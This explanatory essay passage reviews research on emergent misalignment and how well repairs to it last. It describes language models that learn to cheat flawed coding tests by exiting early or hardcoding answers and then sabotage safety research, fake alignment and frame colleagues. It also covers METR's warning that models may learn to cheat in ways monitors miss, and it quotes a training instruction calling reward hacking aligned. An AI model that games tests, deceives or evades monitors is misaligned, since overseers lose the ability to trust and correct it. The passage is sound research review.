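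Deliberately teaching a model to write insecure code is unusual, but flawed tests are common. Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to exploit flawed programming tasks. Jose and Stastny report that these models also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

Jose and Stastny looked for the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems and deliberately made the tests wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected answers into it, and they hinted at both tricks in its instructions. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually cheated almost every time. It also behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming, including one in which it could frame a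 colleague to gain influence. In the runs where it never learned to cheat, its behavior in those situations did not worsen.

A leading explanation is that language models learn to represent many kinds of character from human writing, and that training on bad conduct strengthens the bad ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features that correspond to traits such as deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

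In emergent misalignment, a small error grows large without an explicit maximizer. This isn't quite value fragility, because the small error is in the training and not in the resulting values. But it helps the motivation argument, whose supporters otherwise have to rely on either a bizarre motive or a near miss. If training can turn a minor fault into broadly bad motives, developers who come close to the right training could still end up far from the right values.

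The persona explanation also limits how far this evidence supports the pessimists. If it is right, the models are moving towards characters that people have written about, which developers can recognize and test for, rather than acquiring arbitrary goals from the enormous space of possible ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how badly a model would answer a question from its internal activity on that question before the narrow training.

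Models also differ greatly in how easily this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the susceptibility of eight open models covered almost the full range of its measure. One model barely changed, perhaps because the light training method had little effect on it, so its resistance may not reflect better values. All eight became less coherent, which makes it harder to tell bad intentions from damaged abilities. Before the narrow training, they had already shown deception in 46% to 70% of the relevant tests. None of this shows that a model has the kind of lasting goal, pursued across many situations, that the arguments about takeover require.

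### How well the repairs last

If misconduct spreads by association, developers may be able to change the association. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that exploiting the flaws was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. One of Jose and Stastny's instructions ends with "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models still learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on the tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Similarly, people who bluff at poker don't usually become dishonest at work, perhaps because they know the game allows bluffing.

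Other repairs have worked too. When Jose and Stastny fixed the programming tests so that cheating was impossible, misalignment stayed low. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training on small amounts of harmless data could reverse the effect, even if the data was unrelated to alignment. Vetter and colleagues returned misaligned models almost to normal by adjusting single features. So a small correction can spread as widely as a small fault. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to instil good values by successive corrections, as long as people notice the faults while they can still retrain the model.

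Some repairs could make faults harder to notice. METR warns that if developers penalize whatever cheating a monitor detects, a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests that they instead use the monitor to find flaws in the tests, and fix those. Inoculation prompting is another possible repair, but according to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

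Inoculation prompting also works only while developers control the instructions during training. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could prepare a model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. This succeeded by every test of the model's beliefs. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of answers in which it had cheated. But after the same reinforcement learning as before, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

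Jose and Stastny had hoped to break the link between reward hacking and misconduct, but they suspect the invented documents strengthened it. Such documents were better at creating new links. When they connected reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that later learned to reward hack adopted those views.

There is less evidence that training on written principles has a lasting effect on conduct, and some findings are discouraging. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of early alignment training often didn't survive later training or carry over to more realistic tests. They also cite Khursheed and colleagues, who added invented documents to training on a written set of principles. The documents brought no improvement, and under some conditions the models behaved worse than those trained on the principles alone.

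These findings count somewhat against Turner's hope that an agent which already cares about the right things will keep caring about them as training continues. But they aren't a fair test of that hope, because the documents gave Llama a favourable opinion of reward hacking, and an opinion that a model repeats when asked may be much weaker than a value that has already shaped thousands of its decisions.
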